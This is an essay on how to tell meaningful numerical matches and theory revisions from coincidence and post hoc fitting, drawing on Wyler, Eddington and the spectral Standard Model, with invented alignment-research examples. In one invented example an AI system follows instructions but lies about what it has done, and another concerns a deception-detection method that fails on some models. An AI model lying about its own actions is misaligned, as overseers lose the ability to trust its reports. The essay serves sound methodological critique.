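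All five of Roskies's alternatives contain at least one exponent with a denominator of 3. If Roskies had allowed only whole, half and quarter powers, the computer would have found only Wyler's formula. So the number of alternatives depends on what the searcher regards as a reasonable formula. Finding only Wyler's formula still wouldn't vindicate it, because one match in a search of that size could easily be luck.

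Asher Peres, whose letter appeared next to that of Roskies, estimated by geometry how often such a match should occur. Peres considered only quarter powers, that is, numbers of the form

(2ˣ × 3ʸ × 5ᶻ × πᵗ)^(1/4)

where x, y, z and t are whole numbers. Each choice of the four is a point in a four-dimensional lattice, the equivalent of the corners on a sheet of graph paper. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the requirement that the number should equal 1/α to within 1.5 parts in a million becomes

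4(ln(1/α) − δ) < x ln 2 + y ln 3 + z ln 5 + t ln π < 4(ln(1/α) + δ), with δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶

The points that satisfy this lie in a thin slab between two parallel surfaces. Peres calculated that the slab is about 5.4 millionths of a unit thick. The lattice has one point per unit of volume, so a piece of the slab should contain one point on average if its three-dimensional "area" is 1 divided by 5.4 millionths, or about 185,000. A sphere with that volume has a radius of about 35.

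A match much closer to the centre of the lattice than 35, where the exponents are small and the formula is simple, would therefore be surprising. Wyler's formula has x = 19, y = −7, z = 1 and t = 11, so its distance from the centre is √(19² + 7² + 1² + 11²), or about 23. Peres considered this "quite comparable" to 35 and concluded that coincidence was a real possibility. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the expected number of matches within a distance of 23 is about (23/35)³, or 0.28, which means the chance of finding one that simple is about one in four.

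The two letters show that the agreement between Wyler's formula and the measurement was not strong evidence against coincidence, though neither shows that the formula is a coincidence. Any further support for the formula had to come from its derivation.

### Choices inside the derivation

According to the editor of *Physics Today*, Wyler replied that his formula differed from the others because it came from a theory related to the physical world, through the symmetry of Maxwell's equations.

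This is a weak defence because the theory left several parts of Wyler's formula undetermined. Planck's theory, by contrast, fully determines the factor 2π⁵/15 in the Stefan-Boltzmann law, so it would not matter if a computer found a hundred other expressions with nearly the same value.

One choice was the size of the shapes. Jentschura and Nándori report an objection by B. Robertson, who argued in 1971 that an additional scaling factor would destroy the agreement with experiment. Wyler used shapes of radius 1. If all three had radius r, the volume of D⁵ would grow as r¹⁰, because five complex dimensions are ten real ones, while Q⁵ would grow as r⁵ and S⁴ as r⁴. The expression for α would then change by a factor of r^(10/4 − 5 − 4), or r^(−6.5). A radius 1% larger would make 1/α about 146 instead of 137. A radius of 1 is the usual convention in mathematics, but that is not a physical reason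 to use it for electrons. David Gross (1989), in *On the Calculation of the Fine-Structure Constant*, likewise described the volumes as "strangely normalized".

Another was the quarter power of V(D⁵). Changing only this power to a cube root makes 1/α about 160, and a square root makes it about 217. So the agreement depends on having a good reason for the quarter power. *Relational Approach to Spin Networks* (2008), which credits Wyler with finding the formula and offers its own derivation, argues that his reason for this factor cannot be correct. According to Jentschura and Nándori, R. L. Pease argued that Wyler had also used an incorrect coefficient in the calculation, so the value might not follow from the assumptions.

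Jentschura and Nándori also object on physical grounds that the symmetry in Wyler's argument belongs to an equation for a particle with no interactions, whereas α measures the strength of an interaction.

Even the value to be matched is a choice, because α varies with energy. Gross expected that if a unified theory of forces ever determines a coupling strength, it will do so at energies at least a trillion times higher than those of the heaviest known particles. Physicists will then have to calculate the low-energy value through a long series of corrections. A simple formula that gives 1/137.036 directly would have to skip these corrections.

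Jentschura and Nándori also discuss a formula by Gerald Rosen that depends on a similar choice. It sets α = 4π/(N(N − 1)) with N = 42, which gives 1/137.0324. The 42 comes from a group contained in S₇, the group of all rearrangements of seven objects. Jentschura and Nándori object that nothing in the physics excludes S₆ or S₈, which would give very different values. Setting N to 41 or 43 gives about 1/130.5 or 1/143.7, so the match to α depends almost entirely on the choice of group.

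For a while, even critics thought there might be a missing theory. MathWorld's *Wyler's Constant* quotes Robertson, who had listed errors in Wyler's papers, as saying that this number was still more likely to be derived from a theory than the other numbers that fitted. In 1972 the physicist Stephen Adler called it "a number in search of a theory" and considered the question completely open.

### What better measurements showed

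More precise measurements eventually ruled out the formula as it stood. It still fitted the 1973 value in the Potsdam wiki's *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants 1973*, which had about half the uncertainty of the 1969 value. By the next official review, summarised in Cohen and Taylor's *Fundamental Physical Constants 1986 Adjustments* (1987), the formula was clearly wrong. The latest value in the table comes from Robinson and Zyla's *Physical Constants* (2026).

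| Year | Measured 1/α | Distance from Wyler's value, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 137.03602 ± 0.00021 | 0.3 |
| 1973 | 137.03604 ± 0.00011 | 0.4 |
| 1986 | 137.0359895 ± 0.0000061 | 15 |
| 2026 | 137.035999177 ± 0.000000021 | about 4,000 |

Wyler's value has always been within one part in a million of the measured value, but the uncertainty of the measurement has fallen by a factor of 10,000. One of the products that Roskies found by computer, 137.036007, is now about 11 times closer to the measured value than Wyler's, but it is also wrong, by about 350 standard errors.

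People have kept looking for a theory behind Wyler's number. *Noether's Theorem and its Complement* derives it from the behaviour of two particles in relativity and takes the close match with α as identifying the force between them as electromagnetic. Brandenburg's 2024 conference poster, *A Physical Derivation of Wyler's Formula for the Inverse Fine Structure Constant*, started from the observation that the number was close enough to suggest a derivation might exist. But a theory that gives exactly 137.03608245 gives the wrong answer. It would also need a correction of about six parts in ten million, calculated without reference to the measured value, because a correction the author can choose is another hidden choice.

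### How many numbers simple formulas can reach

Roskies and Peres dealt with one formula. A more general calculation starts from 6π⁵, Lenz's formula for the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. Others later derived the same expression from theory. I. J. Good did so in 1970 by extending Arthur Eddington's ideas, and in January 1971 Wyler published a derivation that used groups. The measured ratio was then 1836.109 with a standard error of 0.011, so 6π⁵, or 1836.118, still fitted.

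Arriving at the same number was weak confirmation of the formula, because everyone concerned could look up the answer. Lubkin also noted that most theorists expected the ratio to depend on the strong force, which acts inside the proton, rather than on geometry. By 1986, better measurements had ruled the formula out.

To judge Lenz's match, Amir and colleagues had to define a family of simple formulas. They built the formulas from 14 constants: the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, Euler's constant (about 0.577), the golden ratio (about 1.618) and its reciprocal. They allowed seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms. Each formula combines two constants with one operation, then combines the result with a third constant. For example, 6π⁵ raises π to the power of 5 and multiplies the result by 6. The golden ratio also appears as a safety threshold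 in one alignment proposal, which a later section examines.

There are 14³ ways to choose the constants in order and 7² ways to choose the operations, so the family has 14³ × 7² = 134,456 members.

The researchers then counted how many numbers of each length the formulas could match. They wrote each number with one digit after the decimal point, so 13.7 has three digits and 1836.1 has five. The formulas matched every number with one or two digits and about 86% of those with three. Finding a simple formula for a three-digit constant is therefore unremarkable, since most three-digit numbers have one.

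The result was very different for five digits, where the formulas matched only about 1.2% of the numbers. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, from 1000.0 to 9999.9. Most of the formulas give much smaller values, and only about 2,000 formulas give values in this range. They would match 2.2% of the numbers if their values were all different, but some coincide.

However, the 1.2% depends on the list of ingredients. When the researchers added constants named after various mathematicians, the share of five-digit numbers rose to 42%. Lenz's formula uses none of the extra constants, but they still count against it, because someone who found a neat formula containing one could have published that instead. The relevant family is every formula that people would have thought worth publishing if it had matched, and nobody can list them all.

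### Comparing digits with choices

These results suggest a rule for comparing a match with the choices behind it. There are slightly fewer than 10ᵈ numbers with d digits. A family of N formulas can match at most N of them, because each formula has only one value. So if a d-digit number has nothing to do with the formulas, the chance that one of them matches it is at most about

N / 10ᵈ = 10^(c − d), where c = log₁₀ N

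The number c measures, in digits, how much choice the family provides. A choice among ten options counts as one digit, and a choice between two counts as about 0.3. For independent choices, the numbers of options multiply, so the digits add. The match is impressive only if d is larger than c. If d exceeds c by two, the chance of a coincidence is at most about 1%, and each further digit makes it ten times smaller.

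Roskies's 14 million expressions provide about 7.1 digits of choice, but the 1971 measurement of α could confirm fewer than six, so by this rule the match was very weak evidence. Planck's factor of 2π⁵/15 agreed with the measured value to seven figures, and the theory left nothing to choose, so all seven digits count in its favour.

The rule gives an upper limit, which can be much too pessimistic. The family that Amir and colleagues studied provides 5.1 digits of choice, so the rule allows no conclusion about a five-digit match. Yet the true chance of such a match was only 1.2%, because many formulas gave the same value or one of the wrong size. A match that fails the test may still be meaningful, but finding out requires a more careful count.

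Undercounting is the more serious danger, because authors list their parameters but seldom the alternatives they rejected. Waiting often solves this. Once a formula is published, the number of choices behind it is fixed, but better measurements can test it against more digits. Lenz's formula matched five digits in 1951 but failed at the sixth when measurements improved.

When waiting isn't possible, one can apply the same search to numbers with no special meaning. Vanchurin, in *Numerical search for a fundamental theory*, tried this with the Weinberg angle, a quantity in the theory of the weak nuclear force. Its measured value was 0.48290 ± 0.00005, which agrees with 2/(1 + π). Vanchurin looked for equally simple formulas for 300 neighbouring intervals of the same width. Only five of them (1.7%) had a formula that used just addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Allowing square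 roots as well raised the figure to 4.7%.

Adding square roots had the opposite effect on another constant, the weak coupling, making it look much more special. Its measured value, 0.6520, looked quite ordinary with four operations. With square roots it matched √π/e, and only about 2% of neighbouring values had as good a match. Vanchurin did not propose either formula as a law of nature, but someone who did could easily have picked the set of operations that gave the more impressive percentage.

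### A constructed example: a safety score

Few alignment proposals predict a number to five digits, but the same accounting works for other results. The following example is invented.

A research group proposes a score for AI systems with five components, each between 0 and 1: refusing dangerous requests, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation, obeying shutdown instructions, and consistency between tests and ordinary use. The group multiplies each component by a weight, adds up the results and calls a system safe if the total is at least 0.72. It tests the score on 12 existing systems, six of which caused a serious incident in their first year. Those six score below the cut-off, and the other six score above it.

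Twelve out of twelve is less convincing than it sounds, because the group reports the weights and the cut-off as parameters but leaves out other choices it made. It took the five components from ten candidates, tested the systems on one of eight available sets of benchmarks, and used an ordinary weighted average when a geometric one, which multiplies the components instead of adding them, would have been just as reasonable.

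| Choice | Declared? | Options | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weights, in steps of 0.1, adding up to 1 | Yes | 1,001 | 3.0 |
| Cut-off, to two decimal places | Yes | 100 | 2.0 |
| Five components out of ten | No | 252 | 2.4 |
| Set of benchmarks | No | 8 | 0.9 |
| Type of average | No | 2 | 0.3 |
| All choices together | | about 400 million | 8.6 |

The score has to match 12 results, each with two possible outcomes. That allows 2¹², or 4,096, patterns, which is worth 3.6 digits. With about 400 million versions of the score available, it would not be surprising if at least one matched the pattern by luck. The 3.6 digits is also a generous estimate. If three of the systems are versions of the same model, they will probably do well or badly together, which leaves about ten independent results, worth 3.0 digits. And if only one of the 12 systems had caused an incident, a score that called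 every system safe would have been right 11 times.

Suppose the group publishes a second paper that derives the weights and the cut-off from a set of axioms. It can then truthfully say that the score has no free parameters. But the three undeclared choices still allow 252 × 8 × 2 = 4,032 versions, almost as many as there are patterns to explain. The axioms may involve choices too. If the group revised them until they gave weights that worked, the freedom in the five declared digits has only moved from the score to the axioms. Wyler was in a similar position, because his formula drew on a mathematical theory that did not determine the radius.

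As with the formulas, the count gives only an upper limit. Many sets of weights sort the systems in the same way, so the 400 million versions produce fewer than 400 million different verdicts. The group can find out how flexible its method is by copying Vanchurin's approach. It would assign the six incidents to the 12 systems at random, search for the version of the score that fits best, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the search finds a perfect fit in 600 of the random cases, the original success is almost no evidence for the method, but if it does so in only three cases, the success is hard to attribute to luck. The search must be free to change the components, the benchmarks and the type of average as well as the weights, or the test will leave out the undeclared choices.

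The group can leave some choices out of the count. If the score separates the systems equally well on all eight sets of benchmarks, choosing one set gave the group no advantage. A choice is also harmless if someone else made it for independent reasons before the results were known. For example, the group could take its weights from an earlier survey of safety engineers.

### Choices in definitions

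The hidden choices in a theorem about AI systems are in its definitions. A researcher who wants to prove that a certain kind of system is safe may try one definition of "safe" after another until the proof works. The resulting theorem is valid, so it isn't a coincidence in the way that a match between a formula and a measurement can be. But the researcher chose the definition partly because it was easy to prove things about, and it may leave out the dangers that made the earlier attempts fail. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the theorem still holds under other reasonable definitions.

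Authors can sometimes use the mathematics to remove a choice that might have produced the conclusion. In their power-seeking theorems, for example, Turner and colleagues covered rearrangements of any reward function instead of assuming one convenient distribution of goals.

The choices in a conditional guarantee include what the world model leaves out and the highest acceptable probability of harm. Developers may choose an exact-sounding limit, such as one in a million, because it is the smallest figure their verifier can prove. Meeting a limit that a regulator fixed before the project began would be better evidence of safety, even if the number were the same.

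## Finding adjustments made after the answer was known

The third check is mainly historical, because it depends on whether developers fixed a limit before or after they saw the results. A post hoc adjustment is a change that someone makes to a theory after learning a result, to make the theory agree with it. The finished paper often shows no trace of such changes, because authors tidy up their arguments before publishing.

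To look for adjustments, a reader should collect every version of a proposal, including drafts, talks and forum posts, and list its claims by date next to the results they concern. If a claim changed after a relevant result came in, the reader should ask whether the author had grounds for the change apart from the awkward result, and whether the revised theory made a new prediction that could easily have failed.

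One example of an adjustment that passed comes from astronomy. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by assuming that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, close to the Sun, to explain why Mercury's orbit was also slightly off. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it.

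Changing a theory is not a fault in itself. But if a change has no independent grounds and leads to no new prediction, the agreement it produces is not evidence for the theory, because the author could have made a different change to fit a different result. A change with good grounds may justify keeping a theory, but fitting a result the author already knew still gives the theory little support, and correctly predicting the next result can give it more.

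### Eddington's 136 and 137

Arthur Eddington was a leading astronomer of the early twentieth century. He helped to confirm Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight in 1919, and he developed much of the theory of the interior of stars. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) describes his later attempt, from 1929 until his death in 1944, to deduce the constants of nature by reasoning alone.

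He started from the equation for the electron that Paul Dirac had published in 1928. It uses arrays of numbers with four rows and four columns, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 independent arrays of this kind. For two particles, one can draw up a table with 16 rows and 16 columns that pairs each array for one particle with each array for the other. If the particles are indistinguishable, swapping them makes no difference, so the entry in row 3, column 7 is the same as the entry in row 7, column 3. That leaves the 16 entries on the diagonal and half of the other 16 × 15:

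16 + ½ × 16 × 15 = 136

Eddington counted the entries in a table and concluded that 1/α, the inverse of the fine-structure constant, was exactly 136. The count is correct, but the step from that number to the strength of electromagnetism is a bridging assumption. Few physicists accepted it, and Wolfgang Pauli called the idea "romantic poetry, not physics" in a letter.

Experiments kept giving a value close to 137. At first Eddington defended his theory, writing in the 1929 paper, "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory." He soon decided that 1/α was exactly 137. He justified the change with the exclusion principle, the rule that no two electrons can be in the same state. He took this to imply that any two elementary particles in the universe are indistinguishable, and argued that this added one unit. In the later form of the argument, which Durham explains in *Sir Arthur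 Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics* (2004), a pair of particles has 136 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, and the electrical energy between them adds one more.

By 1932 Eddington was saying he had obtained 137 "by pure deduction". This is hard to believe, because he had already used his own reading of the exclusion principle to get 136. The same premise had now led to two different numbers, and he had changed his mind about which was right only because of the experiments. Durham, who is sympathetic to much of Eddington's work, also suspects that he forced the result because 136 and 137 were so close.

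The new claim was better than a typical patch in that it predicted an exact whole number, which any reliably measured fractional part would refute. Eddington kept to 137 for the rest of his life, and the measured value is now about 1.7 million standard errors away.

### Eddington's other constants

Eddington calculated many other constants. The first two columns of numbers below come from a table that Kragh reproduces, and the last column gives modern values.

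| Quantity | Eddington's value | Measured in the 1940s | Measured today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.036 |
| Proton mass divided by electron mass | 1836.34 | 1836.27 | 1836.15 |
| Gravitational constant (10⁻⁸ cm³ g⁻¹ s⁻²) | 6.6665 | 6.670 ± 0.005 | 6.674 |
| Magnetic moment of the neutron (nuclear magnetons) | 1.9371 | 1.935 ± 0.02 | 1.913 |
| Mass of the electron (10⁻²⁸ g) | 9.10924 | 9.1066 | 9.10938 |
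| Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | 572.36 | 560 | about 70 |

In the 1940s this must have looked impressive. Measurements have since moved away from most of the values in the table, but not from the electron's mass. Eddington's figure for it was about 20 times closer to today's value than the measurement of the time, and his values for the electron's charge and Planck's constant were also closer than the experimenters'. But a mass in grams depends on a human unit, so Eddington had to start from other measured quantities. Part of his accuracy came from those measurements, including one that physicists had made very precisely from the light of hydrogen.

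The ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's has a more complicated history. Eddington identified the two masses, in suitable units, with the solutions of the equation

10x² − 136x + 1 = 0

One solution is 1847.6 times the other, but the measured ratio was about 1836. According to Durham, Eddington then distinguished these "standard" masses from the "current" masses that an experimenter observes. For the current masses he replaced the 1 in the equation with (137/136)^(5/6), which brings the ratio down to 1836.34.

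Durham attributes the power of 5/6 to dimensional analysis, which here means keeping track of units when converting from one of Eddington's idealised systems to another. If that is right, Eddington was not free to choose it. However, he used many powers of 137/136 in such conversions, including 1/6, 1/4 and 1/12, and also applied them to the experimental data before comparing the data with his theory. Someone who could choose any multiple of 1/12 as the power could change the calculated ratio in steps of about 1.1. About one time in eight, one of those values would by chance be as close to the measured ratio as Eddington's was.

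The most instructive case is the Hubble constant, the speed at which distant galaxies recede for each megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) of distance. Eddington first calculated 528 and took its good agreement with astronomers' observations as evidence that his approach was sound. He later calculated 572.36, against a measured value of 560. He believed he had derived both values from first principles, although the second is 8% higher than the first.

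Today's value of the Hubble constant is near 70. The earlier value was about eight times too large because astronomers had underestimated the distances to other galaxies. Eddington had therefore matched a faulty measurement twice. A theory that correctly determined the expansion rate would have disagreed with the observations of the 1930s, and the disagreement would have lasted for decades.

Durham tested whether the theory could fit the new value. In Eddington's formula, the Hubble constant is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of particles in the universe. Eddington claimed to have deduced N exactly. His last book gives it as 3/2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 2.4 × 10⁷⁹, though elsewhere he used 2 instead of 3/2. Durham instead let N vary and found that a Hubble constant of 72 requires an N of around 10⁸¹. Since estimates of N usually lie between 10⁸⁰ and 10⁸⁵, Durham thought the relation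 still held and was probably more than a coincidence. But this turns a number Eddington had fixed into a free parameter, and the permitted range is so wide that any Hubble constant from about 1 to 280 would have passed.

Eddington did not see agreement with experiment as a serious test. In 1936 he compared it to the perfunctory checks people sometimes make on theorems in geometry. Kragh reports that he tended to accept measurements that agreed with his calculations and to fault those that did not. He advised against putting too much trust in observations "until they have been confirmed by theory". The 1930s value of the Hubble constant met this standard because it agreed with his calculations, but it was later found to be far too high.

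Eddington also worked largely alone. In the 14 research papers he published on his theory between 1929 and 1944, 70% of the references were to his own work, compared with about 10% in physics papers of the period. This is only a warning sign, because anyone who starts a new subject has few others to cite. But it suggests that hardly anyone was in a position to object when the argument changed. Even Erwin Schrödinger, who supported the theory enthusiastically in the late 1930s, later admitted that he couldn't understand an important part of it.

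### A Higgs boson that was too light

Eddington's case is fairly easy to judge because hardly any physicist now defends his theory. An adjustment is harder to judge when the mathematicians and physicists who made it are still developing their framework.

Noncommutative geometry extends geometry to spaces where the result of multiplying two coordinates can depend on their order. Its founder, Alain Connes, proposed in 1988 that spacetime might be slightly noncommutative. *A survey of spectral models of gravity coupled to matter* (Chamseddine and van Suijlekom, 2019) describes the original picture, in which spacetime has two sheets about 10⁻¹⁶ centimetres apart. The Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass, appears as part of the geometry connecting the sheets. In ordinary particle physics, theorists simply add this field to the equations.

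Connes and the physicist Ali Chamseddine developed this idea into a version of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. In the usual Standard Model, the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the Higgs field, is a free parameter. The geometric version relates the Higgs field's interaction with itself to the strengths of the other forces. These relations hold only at an extremely high energy, called the unification scale, so physicists have to calculate how each strength changes at the lower energies they can reach. For this calculation, Chamseddine and Connes assumed a "big desert", with no new particles between those energies and the unification scale.

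In 2006, Chamseddine, Connes and Marcolli, in *Gravity and the standard model with neutrino mixing*, obtained a Higgs mass of around 170 GeV, or about 180 times the mass of a proton. Later papers give the prediction as 167 to 176 GeV, or more loosely as 160 to 180. Nobody had found the particle yet, so this was a real prediction and a risky one. (Other authors made many other predictions. Even within noncommutative geometry, *Non-commutative Geometry and the Higgs Masses* arrived at about 130 GeV from a different model.)

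In 2009 the American laboratory Fermilab ruled out its first Higgs masses, which were in exactly this region, as Chamseddine and van Suijlekom acknowledge. In 2012 physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson near 125 GeV.

In *Resilience of the Spectral Standard Model*, Chamseddine and Connes (2012) recognised two problems. They thought they could perhaps have dismissed the wrong mass prediction, because the calculation extrapolates over such an enormous range of energies. The more serious problem was that the geometric theory requires the strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself to be positive at the unification scale. With a Higgs boson this light and nothing new in the desert, that strength falls below zero at high energies.

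### The field they had neglected

Their solution was a second field, σ (sigma), which gives a large mass to right-handed neutrinos, hypothetical heavy partners of the ordinary ones. In the earlier calculation they had replaced σ with its average value, a constant, assuming it would hardly affect the Higgs mass. In 2012 they let it vary and interact with the Higgs field, and wrote that they had "wrongly neglected" it.

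This has two effects. The interaction between the fields raises the strength of the Higgs field's self-interaction at high energies, which keeps it from becoming negative. It also lowers the mass of the Higgs boson. Something similar happens when a weak spring connects two pendulums that would otherwise swing at different rates: the system no longer has the two original rates. Here the mixing pushes the lighter mass down and the heavier one up. The formula for the lighter mass is approximately

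m = v√(2λ_h) × √(1 − λ_hσ² / (λ_h λ_σ))

where v is 246 GeV, λ_h and λ_σ are the strengths of each field's interaction with itself, and λ_hσ is the strength of the interaction between them. Without σ, only the first factor would remain. Chamseddine and Connes found that the second is about 0.78, so a Higgs boson that would otherwise have a mass of 161 GeV ends up at 125.5.

The revised calculation has two adjustable inputs. One is the unification scale, which can lie anywhere from 6.5 × 10¹² to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ GeV. The other, n, sets how strongly neutrinos interact with the Higgs field compared with how strongly the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, does. For every unification scale in that range, some n gives a Higgs mass of 125.5 GeV. This is unsurprising, because adjusting two inputs to match one number leaves a line of solutions.

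The earlier theory used the same inputs, a unification scale and a ratio of neutrino to top-quark masses, but still gave a range for the Higgs mass only 9 GeV wide. With σ added, the Higgs mass depends on these inputs strongly enough that people can tune it to the measured value. The revised theory therefore agrees with the measurement but no longer predicts it.

The same inputs also determine the mass of the top quark, so the fit has to match a second known mass. That mass came out a few per cent too low, which Chamseddine and Connes expected a more exact calculation to correct. Besnard and Brouder (2020), in *Noncommutative geometry, the Lorentzian Standard Model and its B-L extension*, repeated the analysis and fitted both masses together. The typical error was never much better than 5% until they took into account that σ is too heavy to affect lower energies, which reduced it to about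 3%. Without σ, in their own version of the geometric model, the Higgs mass was more than 30% too large for every choice of inputs. Adding σ therefore improves the fit a great deal, but two adjustable inputs still do not reproduce the two known masses exactly.

The theory predicts a new particle, associated with σ, with a mass of about 10¹² GeV, roughly 100 million times the energy of collisions at CERN's largest accelerator. The particle mixes with the Higgs boson by only about one part in a billion, too little to detect in the Higgs boson's behaviour. *Noncommutative Geometry and Structure of Space-Time* (2018) lists a top-quark mass of around 170 GeV among the framework's predictions, but physicists had already measured that mass in the 1990s.

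Chamseddine and Connes did suggest one prediction that experiments could contradict, which is that there should be no further particles to discover apart from three fields of the same general type as the Higgs field, including σ. Nobody has found such a further particle. However, the framework has since grown to include a larger model with additional particles, which Chamseddine and van Suijlekom describe, so a new discovery might now count against one version and in favour of another.

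### A vindication or a patch

In *Hearing the Shape of the Universe*, Chamseddine (2025) calls the episode "not a patch but a vindication" of the framework. On this view, σ was part of the geometry all along, the wrong prediction came from leaving it out, and including it removes the conflict without adding anything to the theory.

The dates partly support this. Two years before the discovery, Chamseddine and Connes published *Noncommutative Geometry as a Framework for Unification of all Fundamental Interactions* (2010), whose equations already included σ and its interactions with the Higgs field. They also warned that the predicted Higgs mass was quite sensitive to corrections they had not yet calculated. That warning deserves more weight than if they had first given it after the discovery.

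But they used the field to revise their prediction only after experiments had ruled that prediction out. They say they learned of the field's importance from other physicists, who had proposed adding a field of this kind to the ordinary Standard Model to cure the instability. They called it a miracle that the interactions those physicists proposed had the same form as their own. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because such a field has only a few simple ways to interact with the Higgs field.

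Besnard and Brouder, who work on noncommutative models themselves, describe σ as "added by hand". Their objection is more about the rules of the geometry than about when σ was added. In the standard construction, the finite part of the space is the same everywhere, and fields such as the Higgs field arise through a fixed procedure. *Twisted spectral triple for the Standard Model* (2014) explains that one of the framework's axioms, the first-order condition, prevents this procedure from producing σ. In 2010 Chamseddine and Connes had obtained σ by letting a constant, the neutrino mass, vary from place to place. Chamseddine and van Suijlekom concede that this strictly takes the model outside its usual class of spaces, which is the main reason people had disregarded σ. They also concede that full justification came only in later papers.

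Several of those papers were written with the measured mass in mind. In *Grand Symmetry, Spectral Action and the Higgs Mass*, Devastato, Lizzi and Martinetti (2013) proposed a larger symmetry that makes it natural to have the field "necessary to obtain the Higgs mass in the vicinity of 126 GeV". *Higgs mass in Noncommutative Geometry* (2014) says that particle physicists first suggested the field to stabilise the theory, then shows how to generate it from the neutrino mass. Such work can be valuable, and the larger symmetry may turn out to be real. But a justification is weaker evidence if people looked for it because they needed the field than if it had led them to the field.

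"Vindication" seems too strong, because if Chamseddine and Connes had included σ in 2010, they would have obtained a range of possible masses, and nothing in the theory would have singled out 125 GeV. The framework can accommodate the measured Higgs mass, but that mass no longer counts in its favour. "Added by hand" is also a little unfair, because the field was in print before anyone needed it to fit the Higgs mass. The revision had some independent grounds, but it has not yet led to a successful new prediction.

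### The same adjustments in alignment proposals

Someone writing an alignment proposal is more likely to adjust a definition, a threshold or the range of systems the proposal covers than to adjust a calculated number. The following examples are invented.

Suppose a research group claims that its training method produces aligned AI systems, and defines "aligned" as following the developers' instructions. Someone then finds that one of these systems follows every instruction but lies about what it has done. The group replies that the system was never really aligned, because alignment also requires honesty. The new definition may well be better, but if the training method hasn't changed, the group should admit that the method doesn't reliably produce systems that are aligned in this new sense. The group would have a stronger case if it changed the method to reward honesty and predicted how often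 the new systems would lie in situations nobody had tested.

Choosing a threshold using the evaluation data is harder to notice, because the result is a single, unremarkable number. In the earlier example, six of the 12 AI systems had caused serious incidents. Suppose the safety score ranked all 12 at random. If the group decides in advance to call the lower half of the ranking unsafe, it has about a 4% chance of classifying at least nine systems correctly. If it looks at the incidents first and then puts the cut-off wherever it works best, the chance rises to 24%, and on average it will classify 7.7 systems correctly instead of six.

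A group can also narrow the domain of its claim after a failure. It might announce that its monitoring method detects deception in language models, find that the method fails on models that can run programs, and then publish a second version that covers only models that cannot. A narrower claim is often more useful than a false general one, and the proofs about software libraries were convincing partly because their conditions were so specific. But if the group drops every setting where the method failed, the remaining record will be perfect regardless of whether the method is any good. For example, a method that works half the time by luck will succeed in about three settings out of six, and the final paper can report only those three.

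If the researchers already said in the first version that the method depends on seeing everything the model does, they had a reason to exclude models that run programs before anyone saw the method fail on them. If the reason appears only in the second version, readers should check which other settings it rules out and whether the method worked in any of them. If it did, and the researchers excluded only the failures, they are probably not applying their reason consistently.

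When a theorem is revised, it matters whether the change widens or narrows the result. A change that makes the theorem more general, as in the follow-up to the power-seeking theorems, is rarely suspicious. Revisions are more worrying when each one adds an assumption that excludes the latest counterexample, while the safety promised in the introduction still covers AI systems in general.

### Dated versions, preregistration and held-out tests

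The simplest remedy is to keep every version public, with its date and a list of what changed and why. This is particularly easy for machine-checked proofs, because their definitions are computer files and version control can show every altered line. If the definition of "safe" changed the day before the proof first passed the checker, a reader can see the change and examine whether it was made to get the proof to pass.

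Preregistration goes further by requiring researchers to publish their plan before collecting any data. The plan states their prediction, the test they will run, how they will analyse the results, and what outcome would count as a failure. For a safety score, it would include the components, weights, benchmarks and cut-off. For the Higgs mass, it would have meant stating in advance which fields the calculation included and what range of masses the theory allowed. Researchers can still change the plan afterwards, but everyone can see the change.

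A preregistration as vague as "the method will improve safety" is of little use, because the authors can decide later what counts as an improvement. They could also register ten predictions and mention only the one that succeeded, so readers need access to the full list. Some of the best discoveries are surprises that no one could have registered, and researchers should report them as ideas for the next test.

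When the data already exist, researchers can set some aside before they start. They develop the score on one group of AI systems and then test it once on systems they have not looked at. The test needs enough held-out systems to make a lucky result unlikely. If half of all systems cause incidents, someone guessing at random has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right in a test of four systems, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right in a test of ten. Versions of the same model should all go into the same group, because otherwise the researchers have in effect already seen part of the test. Systems released after the score is published are an even better test, since nobody could have used them to adjust it.

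Held-out data also become a weaker test each time they are reused. Suppose a group tries 20 scores on the same four held-out systems, and each score predicts no better than a coin flip. If the scores are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one will get all four systems right.

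## Asking what result would refute the proposal

A held-out test can count against a theory only if at least one of its possible results would contradict the theory. The fourth check is to ask whoever made the proposal to name such a result in advance. A claim is falsifiable if people could actually obtain a result that would count against it.

### Popper's risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous, traces the idea in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) to Vienna in 1919, when students were excited about Einstein's theory of gravity, Marx's theory of history, and the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected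 that the earlier cases were no better evidence, since Adler had used the same theory to interpret each of them.

Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory can explain either man's behavior equally well, neither man's behavior supports it.

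Einstein's theory made the risky prediction that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper admits in a footnote that about half of the shift also follows from older physics, if light behaves like a stream of particles. So the astronomers had to measure the shift precisely enough to tell whether, at the edge of the Sun, it was closer to the older theory's 0.87 seconds of arc or to Einstein's 1.75.

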